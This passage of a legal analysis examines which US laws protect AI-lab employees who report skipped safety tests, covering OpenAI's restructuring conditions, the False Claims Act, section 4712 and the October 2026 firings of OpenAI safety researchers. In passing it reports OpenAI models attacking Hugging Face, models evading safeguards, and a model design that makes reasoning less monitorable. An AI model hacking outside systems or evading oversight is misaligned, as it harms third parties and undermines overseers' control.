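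The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, so its remit should include a model that only staff use.

Neither set of conditions requires OpenAI to run a particular test, hire an outside evaluator or report safety incidents, and neither mentions whistleblowers. The California memorandum doesn't set a fine for a breach, so Bonta would have to ask the court for a remedy, most obviously an order to comply. He also made his decision not to object conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so a false statement during the review could reopen that decision. Even then, a court would probably hesitate to undo a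 restructuring that investors have relied on for more than a year.

OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, whereas a developer can rewrite its published framework on its own. But the nonprofit only has to notify Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority. It also controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up.

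The campaign Not For Private Gain had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* that the safety committee needed more independence. These doubts matter to employees, who will have fewer breaches to report if the committee never issues orders that managers could disobey.

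### Why a report to these attorneys general may be stronger

An employee who reports that OpenAI broke one of these conditions has several advantages over one who reports a breach of the White House Accord. Bonta has a signed agreement, and a court will hear disputes about it. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act also gives him primary responsibility for ensuring that charities comply with their founding documents. The employee can therefore connect the broken condition to a law. If the nonprofit let its company put profit ahead of safety, it may have failed in its charitable duties.

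Section 1102.5 also covers reports to the attorney general, who has a reason to consider them. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general expressly made their decisions depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions.

But the memorandum is an agreement, and section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of a statute, rule or regulation. A court could decide that an employee who reported only a breach of the memorandum had reported a breach of contract. It could instead accept that the attorney general applies charity law to OpenAI through the conditions, so that breaching them is good evidence of a violation. An employee in New York could also argue that Delaware's formal Statement of No Objection is an administrative decision or ruling, which section 740 counts as law. No court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments.

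Whistleblower law might not protect an employee who reports only to OpenAI's safety committee. The committee's chair can halt a release, but he is an outside director of the nonprofit, and OpenAI could argue that he is neither her superior nor her fellow employee. She would be safer if she also told her manager or the attorney general.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding and was never a charity, so no attorney general had to approve its structure. Its main addition to the usual public benefit corporation structure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect directors through a special class of shares. Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually elect a majority of the board.

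Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may lead to a board that cares more about safety, but it gives employees little to report. The trustees choose directors and don't approve individual models, so skipping a test doesn't breach the trust's terms. As Anthropic described it in 2023, only the company and groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough could enforce the trust, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

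If Anthropic stopped the trustees from electing a director, an employee who reported it would mainly be reporting a breach of a private arrangement. If the company had told investors that the trustees were free to choose, she could also report that statement as potentially misleading. It is doubtful whether a report to the trustees themselves would be protected, for the same reason as a report to the chair of OpenAI's committee.

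### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's mission

In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its original form (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had co-founded OpenAI and given it money when it was purely a nonprofit. The next month a federal judge dismissed a separate suit of his against OpenAI over xAI's trade secrets (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

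The verdict did not decide whether the attorneys general can enforce their conditions, because Musk sued in 2024, before the conditions existed, and the attorneys general were not parties. A jury's verdict also sets no precedent, and a jury may reject such a claim without deciding whether a mission is binding, for example because the plaintiff sued too late. The case suggests that a private person will struggle to enforce a company's mission, even a co-founder who can afford years of litigation. Charity law leaves most of this enforcement to attorneys general, so a report to one of them may achieve more than a private suit.

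### How the attorneys general responded to the 2026 incidents

California opened an investigation in September 2026 after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit of November 16 names both the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and the public benefit corporation it controls. He filed it in the same court that hears disputes under the memorandum. But the suit does not rely on charity law, and the complaint's introduction does not mention the memorandum.

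The attorney general could sue under other laws because the memorandum preserves both sides' rights in other litigation. He may have chosen the Unfair Competition Law because it carries civil penalties. The suit may end without a ruling on what the 2025 conditions require.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to give his office timely information about its operations in connection with their regular meetings. If the accusation is true, that promise was not enough to secure OpenAI's cooperation. An employee who knows of an incident OpenAI has concealed could report it as a possible breach of the memorandum.

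Delaware has moved more slowly. Its Department of Justice served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). As of early December, neither attorney general appears to have publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the 2025 conditions.

States that have no agreement with OpenAI have also contacted it about its staff. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general led by Iowa's wrote to Sam Altman. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* reports that they asked OpenAI to ensure that none of its personnel suffered for "any protected whistleblowing activity". This wording doesn't help an employee whose report existing law doesn't protect. Alabama then subpoenaed the names of everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about OpenAI's model testing.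 The list could lead investigators to good witnesses, but OpenAI would have to compile it, and some people may not want to be on it.

### The skipped test under a charter or a condition

In the invented case, the developer promised outside testing in its charter and in a condition set by a state attorney general. Real charters are rarely that specific, and Delaware courts treat a charter much like a contract between the company and its shareholders. The shareholders might have a claim over the skipped test, but an engineer who reported only a breach of the charter would have a weak argument that she had reported a violation of law.

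The attorney general's condition helps her more, particularly if a charity controls the developer. She can tell the attorney general that the evaluator never had access to the model, and that the developer may therefore have violated both the condition and the charity law on which it is based. If she knows that executives told his office the test took place, she should report that too, because they misled the official who supervises the charity.

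OpenAI's actual conditions don't mention outside tests, so her case there would depend on who skipped the test and why. If the Safety and Security Committee had ordered the test and managers gave staff the model anyway, the managers would have defied a power that OpenAI promised both states to preserve. If the company's directors dropped the test to beat a competitor, they would have broken the rule against considering profit. But if the launch team ran out of time and the committee never heard about it, she might struggle to identify a broken condition. She could argue that the launch needed the committee's approval, though the memorandum doesn't specify which actions need it.

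An engineer on the launch team may not know which of these happened, since she doesn't see the committee's minutes. She would have much better grounds for a report if her manager sent her a message saying that the committee wanted the test but the team couldn't wait.

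## Government contracts and the False Claims Act

If a developer puts its promise of outside testing into a contract with a federal agency, skips the test and bills the agency anyway, it may have defrauded the government. The False Claims Act makes a company pay three times what such a fraud cost the government, rewards insiders who expose it, and protects them from retaliation. Two other federal laws protect contractors' employees who report a danger to the public, apparently even if the danger is unrelated to the contract. These two laws may help more AI engineers than the False Claims Act, because little of the public information about federal AI contracts concerns safety testing.

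### When a request for payment is false

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. A company violates it by knowingly submitting a false claim for payment, or by knowingly using a false record that is material to one. Congress relaxed the intent requirement in 1986, after members complained about contractors that charged $7,622 for a coffee pot, according to Littler (2021), an employment law firm. Knowledge includes reckless disregard of the truth and deliberate ignorance, so a developer can't protect itself by keeping the people who approve its invoices from asking about testing.

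An invoice is plainly false if it certifies that the developer ran a test it skipped, but it can also be false if it doesn't mention testing. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the parents of a young woman who had died after mental health treatment sued her clinic, which had violated state licensing and supervision rules (NCBarBlog's *Triple Canopy and Evolving Standards of Materiality*). The clinic had billed Medicaid under codes for particular kinds of counseling. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific representations about a service but omits the supplier's failure to meet a material requirement in a statute, a regulation or the contract.

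The Court also made materiality hard to prove. A requirement can be material even if the contract does not call it a condition of payment, as SCOTUSblog's *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* notes, but calling it one does not necessarily make it material. The agency's conduct is better evidence. Paying in full while knowing that the supplier broke a requirement is very strong evidence that the requirement was immaterial, according to Manatt's *False Claims Act*. So if the developer told the agency that it had skipped the test, and the agency kept paying, the engineer has a weak case of fraud to report.

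Concealing a violation can help show that it mattered. The government alleged that Triple Canopy, a security company that supplied guards for an American air base in Iraq, had falsified scorecards for guards who could not shoot well enough to meet the contract's standard. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2017, partly because the company would have had little reason to hide the failures if they hadn't mattered. An AI developer that invents an evaluation report for the agency's files would create similar evidence against itself.

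### A broken protocol outside the contract

The case most like the skipped test is Brook Jackson's. In September 2020 she worked for 18 days at Ventavia, which ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She told her managers almost daily that staff were breaking the trial's protocol. She then called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her the same day.

Brooks Jackson sued under the False Claims Act, alleging protocol violations in Pfizer's vaccine trial, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed her claims (Truncale (2023), in *United States of America ex rel. Brooks Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*). The Pentagon had agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorized or approved the vaccine. The contract described the trial as "out-of-scope", so the judge found that breaking the trial protocol did not make the invoices false. The government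 had also known about her allegations for years and had kept buying the vaccine.

A developer's safety framework is in much the same position as that protocol. If an agency buys access to a model under a contract that doesn't mention the framework, the developer can break the framework and still send an honest invoice. The act is even less likely to apply to the White House Accord, because the government pays nothing under it.

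If a developer made a promise it never intended to keep, and the promise helped it win a contract, its later invoices can be false even if each one is accurate on its face. Courts call this fraudulent inducement. For example, the developer might have written in its bid that outsiders test every model, with no intention of arranging the tests. The engineer would need some sign that the developer was insincere when it bid, such as a message from that time saying nobody planned to hire an evaluator.

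### What a skipped test could cost

Suppose an agency pays $24 million for a year's access to a developer's models, billed at $2 million a month. The contract requires an outside test of every new model before the developer's own staff use it. Halfway through the year, the developer skips a test, then sends the remaining six invoices, which total $12 million.

The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of between about $14,000 and $29,000 for each false claim. The table uses $20,000 per invoice. In a dispute over the size of the loss, the developer would say that the agency received a working service and lost only the value of the test, perhaps $500,000. The government might say that it lost the whole $12 million because it would never have wanted the service without the test.

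| | Agency lost only the value of the test | Agency lost everything it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $500,000 | $12 million |
| Three times the loss | $1.5 million | $36 million |
| Penalties on six invoices | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $1.62 million | $36.12 million |
| Whistleblower's share if the government takes over her suit (15–25%) | $243,000–$405,000 | $5.4–$9.0 million |
| Her share if she litigates without it (25–30%) | $405,000–$486,000 | $9.0–$10.8 million |

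Most cases settle, usually for less than triple the government's loss. Some AI contracts would yield almost no damages. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1, and triple the loss on such a contract is at most $3. The penalties would still apply, but few lawyers would take the case for a share of them.

### Suits by private persons

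The shares in the table go to relators, private people whom the act allows to sue in the government's name. A relator files the suit in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take it over. The act produced more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal year 2025, according to Chou, McElroy and Chakravarty (2026), in *11th Circ. May Bring Tectonic Shift To FCA Qui Tam Actions*. Relators' shares came to over $330 million, according to the law firm Saul Ewing (2026).

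The government can also end a whistleblower's False Claims Act suit. Brook Jackson was allowed to revise her complaint after the 2023 ruling, but the government then intervened to have her fraud claims dismissed. It argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026 (Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*). An administration that depends on a developer's models could make similar arguments against an engineer's suit.

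Private suits may not survive in their present form. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that they violate the Constitution because relators act as federal officers without being properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that ruling on September 1, 2026. It reasoned that a relator holds no continuing office, since her role lasts for one case, brings no regular pay and can't pass to anyone else. But it sent back to the trial judge the question of whether such suits take too much executive power from the President (Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit’s Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open* (2026)).

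Every appeals court that has ruled on whether private suits under the False Claims Act are constitutional has upheld them, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). Two more appeals courts are considering the question, one of them in a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary's appeal of a $1.64 billion judgment. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in the issue, and four must vote to hear a case for the Court to accept it.

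If the challengers win, an engineer would lose her chance of a reward, and the government would have to bring every case itself. Her protection against retaliation should survive, because she would sue over her dismissal on her own behalf rather than for the United States.

### The cybersecurity settlements

The Justice Department does not appear to have used the act against a developer for breaking an AI safety promise. The nearest precedents are about computer security. In October 2021 the department announced that it would use the act against contractors that misrepresent their security practices, and it has since settled several such cases.

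MORSECORP, a defense contractor, paid $4.6 million in March 2025. It had told the Pentagon that it scored 104 on a scale of security controls that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. The whistleblower received $851,000.

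Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department alleged that the company had sold agencies machines with security weaknesses while falsely claiming that their software met recognized standards. According to the department, these claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. A former employee received $1.9 million of the settlement.

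The Illumina settlement supports the engineer's report because Illumina's failures, like the skipped test, caused no harm. The MORSECORP case also resembles hers because the company had learned from an outsider that what it had told the government was wrong. But MORSECORP had to follow detailed federal security rules and report a numerical score, and AI developers have no equivalent rules or score for catastrophic risk. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether their failures were material.

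The Justice Department also chooses which promises to enforce. Morrison Foerster reports that in April 2026 IBM settled claims under the act over its diversity programs for about $17 million, while denying liability. If the department can treat a contractor's civil rights certification as material, it could do the same with a certification about AI testing, but an employee can't count on that.

### Retaliation for trying to stop a fraud

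The act's retaliation clause, *31 U.S.C. 3730(h)* (2016), protects employees, contractors and agents. It covers lawful acts in support of a suit under the act and "other efforts to stop 1 or more violations". The engineer can therefore qualify by telling her manager, without suing anyone or contacting the government. If she wins a retaliation claim, she can get her job back with double back pay, interest and compensation for other losses.

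The False Claims Act protects an employee from retaliation only if her report is about fraud on the government. Judge Truncale dismissed Brook Jackson's retaliation claim in 2023 because she had complained about patient safety, privacy and broken protocols but had never suggested that anyone was defrauding the government. He added that she might have a claim under another statute. Jackson later filed a nearly identical claim, and the appeals court upheld its dismissal in November 2026.

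The whistleblower law firm Zuckerman Law describes a more forgiving test in *False Claims Act Whistleblower Protection*. An employee doesn't have to use the words "fraud" or "illegal", as long as the employer has notice that litigation is a reasonable possibility. The federal appeals court for California asks whether the employee believed in good faith that the employer was possibly defrauding the government, and whether a reasonable employee might have believed the same. An engineer in San Francisco therefore has more leeway in how she words her report than one in Austin.

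People whose job is to find problems may need to be more explicit than others when they report one. According to *Whistleblower Retaliation*, a law firm's guide, it isn't enough for a compliance officer to show that her employer knew about her concerns; she has to do something more, such as threaten a suit or a government investigation. A developer could try to hold its safety testers to the same standard. A tester can reduce that risk by writing that the company is billing an agency for tested models and that this one was never tested.

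### Contractors' employees who report a danger

Two other statutes protect employees of federal contractors and subcontractors, and neither requires fraud. Section 4701 of Title 10 covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of Title 41 covers those of most other agencies. Under section 4712, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 41*, an employee may report what she reasonably believes is evidence of:

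- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant;
- a gross waste of federal funds;
- an abuse of authority relating to a federal contract or grant;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety;
- a violation of law, rule or regulation related to a federal contract or grant.

Mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law must each concern a contract or grant, but the item on danger has no such limit. A developer could argue that the sentence's closing words, "related to a Federal contract", apply to every item before them, but then Congress would have had no reason to mention contracts separately in the items on mismanagement and abuse of authority.

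The developer's reading is even harder to defend under the defense statute. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code lists danger to public health or safety separately, in item (C), after two items covering wrongs connected with Defense Department and NASA contracts. An older law, *41 USC 265*, protected only reports of a "substantial violation of law related to a contract". Congress had therefore required a connection to the contract before, but did not require one for danger.

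On this reading, an engineer at a company with a federal contract would be protected if she reported that one of its models endangers the public, even if no agency uses that model and she has never worked on the contract. The protection would apply in Texas as well as New York. A court might still hesitate to apply procurement laws to a developer's unrelated research just because the developer sold chatbot subscriptions to the Labor Department. The text supports this reading, but courts have not settled the question for AI developers.

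The list of protected recipients is long but specific. Under section 4712 she may tell:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or the Government Accountability Office;
- a federal employee who oversees or manages contracts at the relevant agency;
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
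- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the contractor who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

The list does not include an official who only uses the model or a government AI expert with no role in the contract. The engineer's own team leader may not count either if handling misconduct is not part of his job, so it would be sensible for her to copy the compliance department on her report. The term "other law enforcement agency" is not limited to federal agencies and might include a state attorney general.

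Unlike under the False Claims Act, the engineer must first complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then decides whether to order relief. If the agency refuses or takes more than 210 days, the engineer can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

| | False Claims Act, section 3730(h) | Section 4712 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the report concern fraud? | Yes | No |
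| Where she starts | Federal court | The agency's inspector general |
| Deadline | Three years | Three years |
| Role of her report in the dismissal | The developer would not have fired her without it | It contributed to the dismissal |
| Back pay | Double | Single |

The standard of proof in the left-hand column comes from the Eleventh Circuit's model jury instruction *False Claims Act*. Under section 4712, once the engineer shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

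Whistleblower protections for government contract work cover some people whom California's law does not. If the developer hired an outside evaluator to carry out a testing term in a federal contract, the evaluator is probably a subcontractor, and its staff could report with protection that they never had access to the model.

Section 4712 does not protect employees of an intelligence agency's contractors who report on that agency's activities, and it does not give anyone a right to disclose classified information. Some AI purchases may also fall outside these statutes. The Pentagon used an "other transaction agreement", which avoids most procurement rules, to buy Pfizer's vaccine and to make a $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025. A developer could argue that such an agreement is neither a contract nor a grant. That argument would fail if the developer also had an ordinary contract with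 a civilian agency, because section 4712 would then apply.

### Safety terms in federal AI contracts

Agencies rarely publish their contracts with AI developers, so outsiders cannot tell how many include a promise about safety testing. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Nvidia, to put their models on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon left out Anthropic after a dispute over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models.

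Most of the public debate has been about what the government may do with the models rather than how developers must test them. In early 2026, OpenAI published some of the wording of its Pentagon agreement, including limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. If the military broke one of those limits, OpenAI would not have submitted a false claim. An order that President Trump signed in July 2025 does place requirements on developers, by telling agencies to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality in contracts for language models. An employee could more easily find a breach of those terms to report than a breach of a testing promise she has never seen.

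A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026 would give employees at the largest contractors more to report. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent describes three main duties:

- tell the department about their security practices, who has access to model weights, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting;
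- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days.

The bill would not require outside testing, but a developer that listed it among its security practices would have to keep certifying that the description was accurate. If the developer then skipped a test, the certification would be false, and an engineer could report a violation of a rule related to a federal contract without having to show fraud or danger.

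Much depends on how the law is drafted. In June 2026, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered an amendment that proposed only voluntary guidance on insider threats for the Pentagon's AI contractors and said that nothing in it would require them to adopt any safeguard (Jackson, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). A contractor that ignored this guidance would break no rule, so its employees would be no better off than they are under the Accord.

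### The skipped test with and without a contract term

Suppose the developer's contract with the agency requires the outside test, and the engineer learns that the evaluator never had access to the model. The developer is about to send an invoice for "models tested in accordance with this agreement". If she tells the compliance department that the invoice would be false, she is trying to stop the developer from defrauding the government, and the False Claims Act should protect her. She should mention the invoice, because a missed test becomes a false claim only when the developer asks for money.

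The contractor statutes might protect her even if the agency had not yet received a bill. Section 4712 defines abuse of authority to include an arbitrary use of authority that is inconsistent with "the successful performance of a contract". An executive who cancels a required safety test to meet a launch date has arguably abused authority in this sense. The engineer could then report the broken promise without proving fraud or danger, which few other laws allow.

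Suppose the contract covers access to the developer's models but doesn't mention testing, and the developer made its promise only in a public pledge. Its invoices are accurate, so the engineer, like Brook Jackson, has no false claim or violation related to the contract to report. She can still use the danger clause, but the lack of testing is weak evidence of a specific danger, as it is under New York law. If she also knows that the model broke into outside systems during the developer's own trials, she has a danger she could report to the agency's inspector general, even if the agency has never used that model.

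## Reports to outside evaluators, rival developers, industry bodies and the press

An employee can report something the law covers and still lose protection by telling the wrong person. Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides audited Boeing's internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They complained to managers about the audits and later talked to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Boeing fired them for giving company information to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled for Boeing, regardless of whether the auditors were right about the controls, because the act protects only reports to the recipients it lists, and journalists aren't among them.

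American law seldom protects reports to outside evaluators, rival developers, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, or journalists. The engineer in the invented case might still want to tell one of them, such as the evaluator who never got the model or a rival that signed the same pledge, because any of them may care more about the skipped test than do the officials she is allowed to tell.

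### Who is on each list

| Law | Ordinary recipients | Outside evaluator | Rival or industry body | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Government agency, superior, colleague who can investigate | No | No | No |
| California, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, covered colleague who can investigate | Only if it runs the developer's internal channel | No | No |
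| New York, section 740 | Supervisor, then public body | No | No | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Government agency, supervisor, officer, director | Possibly | Possibly, if it has a contract with the developer | Possibly, for breaches of the state's AI law from 2027 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Federal agency, member of Congress, supervisor, person working for the employer who can investigate | Possibly | No | No |
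| Dodd-Frank | SEC | No | No | No |
| False Claims Act | No list | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Section 4712 (federal contractors) | Inspector general, member of Congress, contract officials and others | Possibly, if it is a subcontractor | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employer, public authority | Only if it runs the employer's channel | No | In limited circumstances |

The "possibly" entries depend on wording that no court appears to have applied to an AI evaluator. The Illinois provision on supervisors at contracting organizations fits an evaluator the developer has hired and might also fit a rival with an information-sharing contract with the developer.

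Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. An auditor hired under the White House Accord to check a company's controls comes closer to this description than an evaluator who only tests models. The False Claims Act protects lawful efforts to stop a fraud, no matter whom the employee tells. If a developer is about to bill an agency for a test that never happened, telling the evaluator could be such an effort, because the evaluator can contradict the invoice.

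An employee keeps her protection for an earlier report even if she later talks to someone the law doesn't cover. If an engineer writes to California's Attorney General and then calls a journalist, the law still protects her for the letter. But the call gives the developer a lawful reason to fire her, and if it does, it will say the call was the reason.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality duties

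The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, section 1833(b) of Title 18, also depends on the recipient. It covers only confidential disclosures to lawyers or to federal, state or local officials, and documents filed under seal in court. An engineer in San Francisco therefore can't count on it if she sends secret test records to an evaluator, a rival or a journalist, or to the EU's AI Office, which is not a federal, state or local authority.

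An employee may report to an official "directly or indirectly", so she could perhaps give the records to an evaluator with instructions to pass them to the Attorney General in confidence. Using a lawyer would be much safer, because the statute names lawyers.

The immunity protects her from liability under trade-secret law, but it doesn't bar the developer from firing her, and it may not defeat a claim that she broke her contract. It also doesn't excuse breaking into restricted files. She may also have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the suit at the outset because the facts did not yet show that the employee qualified for the immunity.

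California's section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. A developer could therefore argue that it fired the engineer for attaching trade secrets to her report, even if she sent the report to a permitted recipient. SB 53's whistleblower section, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), has no such exception and forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, so a covered employee has a better answer to this argument.

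Confidentiality agreements usually cover far more than trade secrets. The fact that an evaluator never had access to a model is probably not a trade secret, but it may well be confidential under the agreement. An engineer can reduce the legal risk by reporting that fact and the promise it breaks without describing the model's design.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff after investigating their contacts with outsiders. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator it had asked to examine the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

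Balesni also worked on a commitment among several companies to keep AI reasoning monitorable, meaning that people can read what a model writes as it works through a problem and notice any harmful plans in it. Work on such a commitment involves talking to people at other organizations.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The company's inquiry reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

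At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, a safety organization that had examined OpenAI's records of the attack with METR. OpenAI reportedly found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Huo that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what information each mishandled.

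The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, and also posted it on X, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and said they had not dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

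Each of the three also described what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied ever sharing its intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext.
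- Wang said OpenAI cited her opening an executive's email. She had once needed access for recruiting, she said, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. According to Turner, Scorah and Koch, she said she had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

The letter urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, to keep its promise to give outside evaluators a place inside the company, and to let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify restricting METR's access. OpenAI gave Huo a memo in which a research leader at the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the firings.

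In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the firings. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested an answer by November 13, but members of Congress writing on their own can't compel one. By early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and none of the three appears to have sued. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, not retaliation.

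### Which laws could have applied

If OpenAI fired Korbak for talking to METR, as he says, California's whistleblower statutes probably would not protect those conversations, because METR is neither a government agency nor an OpenAI employee. Korbak may well be right that the company had authorized him to talk to METR, which would be a good defense if he were accused of breaching confidentiality. But an employer may dismiss an at-will worker for doing his job in a way it dislikes, unless some law forbids that reason.

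The three would have a stronger claim if they had reported a violation inside OpenAI and could show that the company fired them for it. The Free Press Journal reports that they campaigned internally to keep AI systems open to scrutiny, but arguing for a better policy is not the same as reporting a violation. Section 1102.5 would probably cover an employee who told a manager that Astra's release departed from OpenAI's SB 53 framework, or that a public statement about monitoring was misleading. Nothing made public so far shows whether any of the three made such a report.

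Korbak and Balesni investigated a company's loss of control over its models, so they were probably covered employees under section 1107.1. Whether Wang was covered depends on what her job as a program manager involved. Section 1102.5 applies to all three, and it also forbids employers from punishing someone because they believe she has made, or may make, a protected report. That would help the three if OpenAI had feared a report to a regulator, but not if it feared only a leak to Greenblatt.

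Federal law offers OpenAI employees less protection. OpenAI was not a listed company, so Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply, and Dodd-Frank would protect them only if they had already reported to the SEC. OpenAI does have federal contracts, so section 4712 might protect a warning about a specific danger to the public if the employee gave it to a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct.

California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include text messages. But an employer may ask if it reasonably believes the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Whether this exception covers OpenAI's request to see private chats depends on what the company knew when it asked.

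Two other OpenAI employees made a better choice by taking their concerns to executives. Months before the Hugging Face attack, they warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the House letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Section 1102.5 would protect such a warning if the employee reasonably believed that OpenAI's published framework required better monitoring.

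Aschenbrenner had earlier faced the opposite problem. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he said that human resources gave him an official warning for sending OpenAI's board a memo about weak security. A board is a sensible recipient for such a memo, but this happened before SB 53, and poor security at an AI company did not necessarily break any law.

### An evaluator named in the developer's own framework

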